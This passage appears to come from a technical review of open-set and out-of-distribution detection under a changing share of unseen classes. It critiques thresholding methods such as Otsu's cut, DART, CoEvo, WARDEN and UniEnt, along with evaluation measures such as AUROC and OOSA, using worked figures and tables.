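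A better detector does not necessarily fix this. In the earlier case of means six standard deviations apart, a cut halfway between them made almost no errors. At a 3% share, Otsu's method puts the cut in the gap and rejects about 0.2% of known-class inputs. At a 1% share, it cuts through the known group and rejects 44% of it. Otsu's method picks the cut that removes the most variance, and separating a small group removes very little. At a 1% share, a cut in the gap removes 0.36, while a cut through the known group removes 0.73. At a 3% share, the figures are 1.05 and 0.97.

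### Detectors built on Otsu's cut

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, use Otsu's method in DART, a detector for images whose appearance changes over time, for instance because of the weather. DART keeps two prototypes, one for known classes and one for unseen classes. Each is an average of the network's internal features. In the first batch, DART applies Otsu's method to the maximum softmax probability and averages the features of each resulting group. For later batches, the OOD score is

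s = d_K / (d_K + d_U)

where d_K is the distance from an image to the known prototype and d_U is the distance to the unseen one. An image at distances of 2 and 3 scores 0.4. DART applies Otsu's method to these scores, drops outliers from each group, and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores.

The main tests used batches of 100 known-class and 100 unseen-class images, the mix that suits Otsu's method best. If a batch instead had 180 known-class and 20 unseen-class images, with scores like those in the two-normal example, the group labelled "unseen" would contain about 66 known-class images and 19 unseen-class ones, so the unseen prototype would mostly describe known classes.

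Lee and colleagues did vary the share in an appendix, using ImageNet photographs as known classes and pictures of plants and animals as unseen ones. They also tried starting with five balanced batches and then updating the prototypes more slowly:

| Share of unseen-class images | AUROC, normal start | AUROC, balanced start |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 96.5% | – |
| 20% | 93.9% | – |
| 10% | 70.3% | 96.2% |
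| 5% | – | 95.3% |
| 1% | – | 89.2% |

AUROC does not depend on the share of unseen-class inputs when the scores are fixed. Here it falls by 26 points because changing the share changes the prototypes and therefore how the images are ranked, and no choice of threshold can correct the ranking.

The balanced start works well, but it requires about 500 unseen-class images if the batches hold 200 each. At a 1% share, someone would have to find them among about 50,000 incoming images. A user who had done that could set a threshold from the labelled examples instead. The published AUROC also appears to be an average over batches, so it may not show a decline later in the stream.

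DART can fail badly when the known classes change in appearance more than the unseen ones. When Lee and colleagues corrupted the known-class images severely and the unseen-class images only mildly, AUROC fell to 0.3%, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. They consider this unlikely because weather or a faulty camera would normally affect all images alike. That reasoning suits camera images better than research fields, which can change independently of one another.

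CoEvo, the detector introduced in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar cut. It uses a network trained on images and text together to compare each image with the names of the known classes, with unrelated words, and with images it has stored from earlier in the stream. CoEvo stores images on one side of the cut as known and those on the other side as unseen, but it does not store images close to the cut.

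CoEvo's published formula adds the variances of the two groups without weighting them by size. If there are no unseen-class inputs and the scores follow a normal curve, the cut still falls at the mean. If they follow an exponential curve, the cut falls at the most familiar scores, so almost every input is wrongly flagged as unseen. Skewed scores therefore increase the number of wrongly flagged inputs here, whereas they reduced it with Otsu's own formula.

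CoEvo was tested with ratios of known to unseen images from 1:100 to 100:1. One version had an FPR95 (here the share of unseen-class images accepted) of 5.3% at equal numbers, and 17.0% and 14.8% at the two extremes. The rounding of the published figures suggests that the paper may have swapped known and unseen images, but the results at both extremes are similar. The same detector without updates had an FPR95 of 20% to 26% throughout, so updating helped at every ratio, though much less at the extremes.

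These results concern how images are ranked. FPR95 uses a threshold set from labels, so it does not show how many known-class images fall on the wrong side of CoEvo's own cut. A test in which the adaptive cut beat nine fixed ones has the same limitation, so it supports using the adaptive cut to choose which images to store, but not to make the final decision.

CoEvo took the idea for its threshold from *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which shows that a threshold meant to separate two groups can fail when one is empty. The paper's detector was ineffective on streams with no unseen-class images until the researchers inserted artificial noise images. Adding one after every two, four or eight test images worked. Even the lowest rate makes noise 11% of the stream, so there are always two groups to separate. But noise may be much easier to recognise than a new class,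 so a threshold that separates noise from photographs could still accept photographs of unseen classes.

### Detectors that store what they reject

When a detector stores the inputs it rejects, one mistake can also affect later decisions. Suppose it wrongly stores a paper on an unusual topic in a known field as an example of a new field. The next paper on that topic resembles the stored one, so it gets a higher score and the detector is more likely to store it too.

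Balachandran measured this effect on the same 96 combinations of networks and datasets used to test CDC. Unseen-class inputs made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream, and either were mixed in evenly or arrived in bursts. One detector, modelled on an earlier method called OODD, added a fixed fraction of each batch to a store of inputs presumed to come from unseen classes. Another, modelled on AdaODD, stored the most familiar inputs as examples of known classes.

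Let ρ be the fraction of the unseen store that actually consists of known-class inputs. Balachandran found that the fraction of wrong inputs among new additions was close to a straight line:

q(ρ) = a + b · ρ

Here a is the fraction that would be wrong even if the store were clean, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. The store stops changing when new additions are as impure as its contents, so that ρ = a + bρ, or

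ρ = a / (1 − b)

Balachandran's fitted values of a and b give the following levels:

| True share | a | b | Long-run fraction of wrong inputs (calculated) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At a 10% share, feedback compounds a modest error rate until about three quarters of the store is wrong. At a 1% share, feedback hardly matters because almost every addition is wrong from the start. The detector must add a fixed fraction of every batch, even when the batch contains nothing new, so the limit derived earlier for quotas applies. If it stores 10% of a stream in which 1% of inputs are new, at least 90% of what it stores must belong to known classes.

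Bursts make the problem worse when the average share is low, because they leave many batches with no unseen-class inputs. In bursty streams with shares of 10% or less, over 90% of the inputs stored as unseen-class were actually from known classes. AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 percentage points compared with the same detector without updates. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a maximum, but the main text gives it as a mean and reports losses of up to 41 points in single settings. At a 1% share, all 96 settings got worse.

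In a repeat with new random seeds, the average loss was 11.4 points, so only the size of the loss is uncertain. The loss also wasn't limited to one storage setting. In a smaller test, the average loss grew from 8 points when the detector stored 5% of each batch to 37 points when it stored 50%. The detector that stored familiar-looking inputs lost only 2.6 points in the main test. When unseen classes are rare, most familiar-looking inputs do belong to known classes, so relatively few unseen-class inputs enter that store.

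A user might mistake the collapse for a period with few new classes. The detector with the unseen store rejected almost nothing, so its false-alarm rate fell towards zero.

Balachandran also defines a critical share, the lowest share at which more than half of the store is wrong, and reports that the theory predicts it in every setting. This is a weak test because the stores were most contaminated when unseen classes were rarest, which put the critical share at about 1%, the lowest share in the experiment.

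Balanced tests can hide the problems that a changing share causes. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where half of each batch came from unseen classes, OODD reached an average AUROC of 83.6% and DART 77.7%. No other method exceeded 70%.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, breaks the feedback by selecting inputs for the store without using the store's contents. It compares each input with a frozen reserve of known-class inputs, using a fixed score. It also has no quota. An input qualifies only if its conformal p-value is at most about 0.006, and the limit is stricter when few inputs qualify together. With the published settings of 64 inputs per batch and a reserve of 1,500, WARDEN stores nothing unless at least nine inputs in the batch qualify. A batch of known-class inputs will almost never meet that requirement, but when new-class inputs are rare and spread evenly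 across batches, most batches will not meet it either.

In the main tests, at most 11.1% of WARDEN's store was wrong. WARDEN's AUROC did not fall, but only because it ranks inputs by the original score alone. WARDEN does use the store to decide which inputs to reject, but the median gain in recall from doing so was zero. Because WARDEN splits its false-alarm budget between the score and the store, its recall was about 11 points lower than if it had used the whole budget for the score.

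So WARDEN makes the store safe but not useful. Even a store without mistakes might not help much. Adding thousands of correctly identified known-class inputs to the other detector's store changed AUROC by less than half a point. These results apply to features that Balachandran had already rescaled and decorrelated, and a store might help more with other features. The reserve also came from held-out test data, whereas a user with an older reserve would face the stale calibration that CDC tries to correct.

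### Networks that retrain on each batch

Some systems change the classifier itself as inputs arrive, which is called *test-time adaptation*. The basic method, Tent, adjusts a few of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes the network more confident. This can help it adjust to noise or blur, but it also makes it more confident about images from unseen classes.

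*Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) addresses this with UniEnt, which lowers entropy for inputs that seem known and raises it for those that seem unseen. To tell them apart, UniEnt measures how similar each input is to prototypes of the known classes, fits a mixture of two normal distributions to those similarities, and assigns each input to the more likely distribution.

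Unlike Otsu's method, a mixture model estimates the size of each group. If the similarities follow two normal curves and the fit recovers them, the resulting cut minimises errors at the true share, even a low one. But the curves are hard to estimate from a single batch. A batch of 200 with a 1% share contains about two unseen-class inputs, and the model fits two curves even when the batch contains no unseen-class inputs.

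The filter makes many mistakes even when unseen classes are common. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested it on corrupted photographs from ten known classes, mixed equally with pictures of house numbers. The filter rejected 77% of the house numbers. But the share of known-class images that UniEnt classified correctly fell from 84.6% without rejection to 68.5% with it, so the filter rejected about a fifth of the images that the network would have classified correctly.

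A fixed threshold on the entropy of UniEnt's predictions did better than the filter, scoring 77.4% against 72.8% on the average of known-class accuracy and recall. Li and Shelhamer chose the threshold using labelled images with other kinds of corruption, and it was also the best threshold for the test images. The share of unseen-class images stayed at 50%, so the threshold was not tested on a changing share.

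*Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) found a worse failure with 100 known classes and texture photographs as unseen inputs. UniEnt's filter classified more than half of the known-class images as unseen, so the network learned to be less certain about them. The paper attributes the filter's errors to its reliance on knowledge from the original training data, which no longer fits the corrupted images.

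Li and Shelhamer also varied the share of unseen-class images in each batch between 25%, 50% and 75%. The known classes were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the unseen-class images showed related objects. They severely corrupted both groups of images and let the networks keep adapting as the type of corruption changed. OSTTA, another method in the test, ignores inputs whose predictions become less confident after an update. They measured accuracy on known-class images only, with no rejection.

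| Method | Accuracy at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Tent | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 45.2% | 42.7% | 39.2% |
| UniEnt | 36.7% | 35.5% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 50.1% | 53.6% |
| OSTTA | 40.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% | 43.8% | 43.0% | 41.9% |

The network without adaptation is the control. It scores each image independently of the rest of the batch, so its results do not change with the share, and the changes in the other rows come from adaptation. UniEnt and OSTTA roughly double the control's accuracy but lose 4 to 5 points as the share rises. Tent does worse than the control at every share.

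Accuracy in the table consistently gets worse as the share rises. Li and Shelhamer write that all detection measures do too, but UniEnt's AUROC improves from 47.2% to 53.6%. The improvement has little practical value, because random scores would give 50%. None of these networks ranks the images well enough for any threshold to work, so the experiment is more informative about classification than about rejection. It also includes no shares below 25%, where Otsu's method and the stores performed worst.

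In a second experiment, Li and Shelhamer placed one, two or three batches of only unseen-class images between batches of only known-class images. They conclude that the methods are highly sensitive to the share in mixed batches but largely insensitive to the number of unseen-only batches. However, the two experiments cover different ranges. One, two and three unseen-only batches correspond to overall shares of 50%, 67% and 75%, with nothing to match the 25% setting. Comparing accuracy at equal overall shares removes most of the contrast for three of the methods:

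| Method | 50%, mixed | 50%, alternating | 75%, mixed | 75%, alternating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tent | 5.6% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| UniEnt | 35.5% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| OSTTA | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| SAR, batch normalisation | 26.3% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| SAR, group normalisation | 30.2% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 31.4% |

For Tent, UniEnt and OSTTA, the overall share of unseen-class images seems to matter more than how the images are arranged. The arrangement does matter for SAR, which skips inputs with high entropy or unstable updates.

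SAR's results also depend on how the network rescales its internal values. With *batch normalisation*, an adapting network rescales each feature using the mean and spread of the current batch. Unseen-class images change both, and so change the scores of known-class images in the same batch. The false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold can then depend on the share of unseen-class images, but the earlier derivations assumed it did not. *Group normalisation* and *layer normalisation* avoid this because they rescale each image using only its own values.

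As the share in mixed batches rose from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% with batch normalisation and from 35.3% to 28.7% with group normalisation. With layer normalisation it stayed between 53.7% and 55.6%. Li and Shelhamer call layer normalisation the most stable in their analysis but group normalisation the most stable in their conclusion. These figures favour layer normalisation, but part of its advantage may come from the network. That version of SAR used a transformer, while the other two used a convolutional network.

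## How should fixed and robust methods be compared when the set of classes changes?

A fair comparison tests each method at several true shares of unseen-class inputs, including zero, and with several wrong guesses of that share. Researchers also have to set every threshold before looking at the test labels and include simple rules, such as rejecting nothing, in the comparison. None of the studies described so far does all of this.

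### Creating the unseen classes

Hiding one class at a time, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their static collections, gives every class a turn as the new one. With ten classes of equal size, the true share π is 10% only if the test contains the same fraction of each class. Suppose each class has 1,000 papers, and the researcher holds back a fifth of each known class for testing but puts the whole hidden class into the test. The test then has 1,000 new papers and 1,800 known ones, so π is 36%.

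Splitting the classes into a known group and a hidden group usually produces larger shares of unseen-class inputs. How closely the hidden classes resemble the known ones depends on the split. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier trained on some breeds of dog, for which a husky is much harder to recognise as new than a bird. In their results, a score based on Mahalanobis distance caught 75% of texture photographs at a 5% false-alarm rate when all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were known. When they instead hid some classes from each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups, the same kind of score caught 40% of the hidden images. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study the extreme case, in which a new class is so close to a known one that the classifier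 accepts it with high confidence.

Researchers can also take unseen classes from other datasets, which gives them even more choice. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, collected 200 such datasets and tested one detector on 150 of them. Its AUROC ranged from about 57% to 100%, so the same detector can look nearly useless or perfect depending on the dataset.

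Following real time steps removes this freedom. New classes then appear at their natural share and resemble the old ones as closely as they do in practice, while the known classes drift too. But time steps provide few new classes. The smaller venue collection has only four, so one unusual journal could decide the result. It makes sense to use hidden classes for controlled experiments and time steps as a final check.

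A test over time must include periods in which no new classes appear. In the smaller venue collection, no venue first appears between 2008 and 2011. Recall and AUROC are undefined in those years, so a script may skip them and omit their false alarms. If a collection receives 1,000 papers a year for ten years and new classes appear in only two, a 10% quota produces 800 false alarms in the other eight. *Anomaly detection for machine learning redshifts applied to SDSS galaxies* (2015) describes the same problem in astronomy, where a detector configured for many bad measurements removes good ones if there are no bad ones. The false-alarm rate in periods without new classes should be reported separately, because averaging it with other periods can hide it.

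### Varying the two shares separately

The true share π and the assumed share q form a grid. For a quota, we can calculate every cell from the limits derived earlier, without an experiment. Each cell gives the highest possible precision, then the highest possible recall. The middle column is the 10% quota.

| True share | Assumed share 1% | Assumed share 10% | Assumed share 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
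| 0% | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – |
| 1% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
| 10% | 100% / 10% | 100% / 100% | 20% / 100% |
| 50% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 100% |

A study would replace these limits with measured values for each method, including the quota. A method that tolerates wrong guesses should beat the quota away from the diagonal, where the two shares differ.

With a frozen detector and a fixed cut-off, one measurement of recall and the false-alarm rate is enough to calculate the results at any unseen-class share π. A method that learns from incoming inputs needs a new run at each share. A researcher with 9,000 known-class and 1,000 unseen-class inputs can create a 1% share by keeping all the known-class inputs and drawing 91 unseen-class inputs at random. A recall of 64% measured on 91 inputs has a typical error of about five percentage points, so it is worth repeating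 the draw and reporting the spread.

Published studies cover only parts of this grid. Fourure and colleagues set their thresholds from the true proportion, so they stayed on the diagonal. Liu and colleagues overstated the share by at most one point, which kept them very close to it. Li and Shelhamer's 2026 benchmark varies the true share but has no assumed share. Hoffmann and colleagues held q at 10% across collections with different π, but the papers and the detector also differed between collections. They also varied q on three collections where new classes were fairly common.

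In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) varied only the assumed share of anomalies in the training data, for three standard detectors on six datasets. As the guess got worse, accuracy fell for all three detectors on credit-card fraud, but mostly not on the other datasets, where they had expected it to fall too. Some wrong guesses even improved it. But half of the test inputs were anomalies. A detector that assumes too many anomalies will probably reject more inputs, which does little harm to accuracy when anomalies are that common.

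*Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (2026) estimates an average from data of which 10% is corrupted. The error was 0.42 when the assumed corrupted share was 5%, but stayed below 0.09 for assumed shares from 10% to 20%. Overestimating the share did little harm there because discarding some good data barely changes an average, whereas a rejection rule raises a false alarm for every good input it discards.

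*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) comes closest to a full grid, since it varies both the assumed and the true share. But its shares also describe training data, and it measures results by AUROC, which does not test a threshold. For decisions about unseen classes, most combinations in which the assumed and true shares differ remain untested, especially those with a true share below 10%.

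### What each measure hides

The next table varies only the true share of unseen-class inputs. It uses the two-normal example with the cut-off at 1.645, which rejects 5% of known-class inputs and 64% of unseen-class inputs.

| Measure | True share 50% | True share 10% | True share 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 92% | 95% |
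| Accuracy of rejecting nothing | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Macro F1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Plain mean of known and unseen accuracy | 79% | 79% | 79% |

AUROC does not change, so it cannot show how many rejections will be right. Average precision falls by more than two thirds and therefore means little without the share used to measure it. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), for example, uses one unseen-class input for every five known-class ones throughout, so its precision-recall figures apply to a share of 17%.

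When unseen-class inputs are rare, a method can score high accuracy by rejecting nothing. Accuracy can also mislead when they are common. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) points out that if most test inputs come from unseen classes, accuracy can be high even when the system classifies inputs from known classes badly.

The nearly equal macro F1 scores at 50% and 10% are misleading. F1 for unseen classes falls from 0.76 to 0.61 while F1 for known classes rises from 0.82 to 0.95, and these changes nearly cancel in the average.

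The plain mean in the last row is a version of *normalized accuracy*, a weighted average of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on unseen classes. It stays at 79% even when only 1% of inputs come from unseen classes and about nine in ten rejections are wrong. *OpenAUC* (2022) notes that choosing better weights is hard because nobody knows the share of unseen-class inputs in advance.

*OpenAUC* proposes a measure that uses neither weights nor a threshold. It takes random pairs of one known-class and one unseen-class input, and counts a pair as a success only if the classifier labels the known one correctly and the unseen one has the higher OOD score. This improves on AUROC, which ignores errors among the known classes, but it still does not test the choice of threshold. *GHOST* raises a similar objection to areas under curves in general, because they combine all possible thresholds while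 a working system uses one.

Results are most reusable when they give the false-alarm rate, recall, and the fraction of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly, separately for each cell of the grid. Readers can then calculate precision, or a total error score that weights false alarms and misses as they see fit.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), build the choice of threshold into the measure itself. Their *Operational Open-Set Accuracy* (OOSA) starts from this quantity:

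accuracy(τ) = w · C(τ) + (1 − w) · R(τ)

Here C(τ) is the fraction of known-class inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, R(τ) is recall, and w is the weight on known-class inputs, normally their share of the data. (The paper calls the weight α.) The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect validation inputs from the known classes, and a *surrogate set* from classes that stand in for the unseen ones.
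2. Find the threshold with the highest accuracy on these inputs.
3. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to test inputs that include different unseen classes, and report the accuracy.

The known classes in their experiments were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The surrogate set came from a collection called 21K-P Hard, whose classes were chosen for their similarity to those of ImageNet, and the test used seven other sets of unseen images. They compared several scores, including maximum softmax probability (MSP), NNGuide, which adjusts the classifier's confidence by an image's similarity to training images, and their own PostMax. PostMax divides the network's largest output by the length of its feature vector. These are some of the results for one of the networks:

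| Unseen images | AUROC, PostMax | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, NNGuide | OOSA, PostMax | OOSA, MSP | OOSA, NNGuide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenImage-O | 95% | 88% | 88% | 86.4% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Places | 89% | 83% | 85% | 78.5% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| SUN | 90% | 84% | 85% | 79.5% | 75.8% | 74.9% |
| NINCO | 87% | 83% | 69% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 62.5% |

PostMax had the highest OOSA on all seven sets, with both of the main networks. But a higher AUROC did not always mean a higher OOSA. NNGuide had a higher AUROC than MSP on Places and SUN but a lower OOSA. On NINCO, PostMax led by four points in AUROC but only a tenth of a point in OOSA.

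The results depend heavily on the surrogate set. In a second experiment, Cruz and colleagues set the threshold with an easier surrogate set and tested on 21K-P Hard. PostMax still had a higher AUROC than MSP (77% against 73%), but its OOSA was lower (63.4% against 67.3%). The easier surrogate is probably not the only cause. Half of the validation images came from unseen classes, compared with 83% of the test images, so the assumed share was also wrong.

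The supplement varies the assumed share more directly, through the weight w. As the implied share of unseen-class images rose from 50% to 83%, PostMax's average OOSA fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and NNGuide's from 0.70 to 0.60. MSP and two other scores all fell to 0.53. Judging from the sizes of the test sets, rejecting every image would give the same result, so the wrong weight apparently led to a threshold that accepted no images. Cruz and colleagues averaged these results over test sets whose true shares ran from 34% to 83%, so the results do not show how the drop in OOSA depends on the true share, π, and they do not cover cases where unseen-class images are rare.

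Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, cite a finding that over 40% of the 21K-P collections overlaps with ImageNet, so many of the "unseen" surrogate images showed known classes. They repeated the protocol with 10,000 images from OpenImage-O as the surrogate. PostMax still beat MSP in 19 of 20 combinations of network and test set, and their new score, COSTARR, beat PostMax in all 20. However, one of the four test sets was the rest of OpenImage-O, and using a surrogate from the same source as the test set makes choosing a threshold too easy.

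*SmoothOperator* (2026) leaves out OOSA because the surrogate that OOSA requires often comes from a different dataset. It instead reports accuracy on known classes at the threshold that accepts 5% of unseen-class inputs. Finding that threshold takes labelled unseen-class inputs from the test set, so the result is partly an oracle result, and using an imperfect surrogate is closer to what a user would face.

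### Baselines

Five simple rules belong in every comparison, applied to the same scores as the methods under test:

- *Reject nothing*, which is hard to beat when new classes are rare.
- *Reject everything*, which is hard to beat when they are common.
- *A quota at the same q*, which shows what a robust method adds to the guess.
- *A quantile of known-class scores*, such as a 5% false-alarm rate. A method that requires a guess about the share should do better.
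- *The oracle threshold*, recalculated at each true share. It shows how much of the loss comes from the threshold and how much from the scores, but it is a reference and not a competitor.

The 2023 graph study lacked the first and third of these. The second can matter just as much. One of the seven test sets in the OOSA study had 50,000 unseen-class images and 10,000 known ones, so rejecting everything would get 83.3%. PostMax, the best of the five scores, reached 81.8%.

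### Tuning and repeated splits

The known classes, the unseen classes used for tuning, and the unseen classes used for testing must not overlap. When a test spans several time periods, classes that appeared in earlier periods can be used for tuning. Pretrained networks make this separation harder to maintain. For example, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues start from a network trained on ImageNet and use Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, as one of their unseen collections.

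A single choice of hidden classes can favour one method by chance. In one set of results with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the Mahalanobis score detected 41% of CIFAR-10 images at a 5% false-alarm rate, while NNGuide detected 10%. With handwritten digits as the unseen classes, NNGuide detected 33% and the Mahalanobis score 19%. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) averages a rule's accuracy over several unseen datasets for this reason. An average alone would hide a reversal like this one, so the spread across datasets should be reported too.

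DCV-ROOD, proposed by Urrea-Castaño and colleagues, repeats the evaluation using *dual cross-validation*. It divides the known-class inputs into, say, five parts with the same mix of classes. It also divides the unseen classes into five groups, keeping each class whole so that no unseen class appears in both training and testing. Each round tests on one part and one group. It trains on the other parts, and also on the other groups if the detector learns from examples of unseen classes. Where classes form a hierarchy, DCV-ROOD treats some classes from every broad group as unseen, so that separating known from unseen classes is not as easy as separating dogs from birds.

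The DCV-ROOD paper checks its method by first comparing eight detectors on 100 random splits to find which pairs differ significantly, then running DCV-ROOD ten times. For pairs that differed significantly in the random splits, an average of 8.0 to 9.9 of the ten runs found the same difference, depending on the measure and the significance level. Agreement was lowest for accuracy at a fixed threshold, the kind of result that matters most here. For pairs with no significant difference in the random splits, an average of 0.5 to 2.1 runs found one anyway. DCV-ROOD does not vary the true share of unseen-class inputs, so researchers would have to repeat it for each cell of the grid.

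### A ranking that reverses

Take the two-normal detector again and compare a fixed cut-off with a 5% false-alarm rate against the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a 10% target, which adjusts to the incoming batch. With large samples, the percentages of wrong decisions are:

| True share | Fixed cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg | Reject nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5.0% | Close to 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
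| 10% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 20.6% | 24.6% | 50.0% |

A study at a 1% share would favour Benjamini–Hochberg, although at that share it does hardly better than rejecting nothing. A study at 50% would favour the fixed cut-off. The plain mean of known and unseen accuracy would miss this reversal because it is higher for the fixed cut-off at every share above zero, at 79% throughout, compared with 51%, 60% and 75% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

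The share at which the ranking reverses also depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the ranking reverses just below 10%. If a miss is ten times as bad, it reverses just below 1%.
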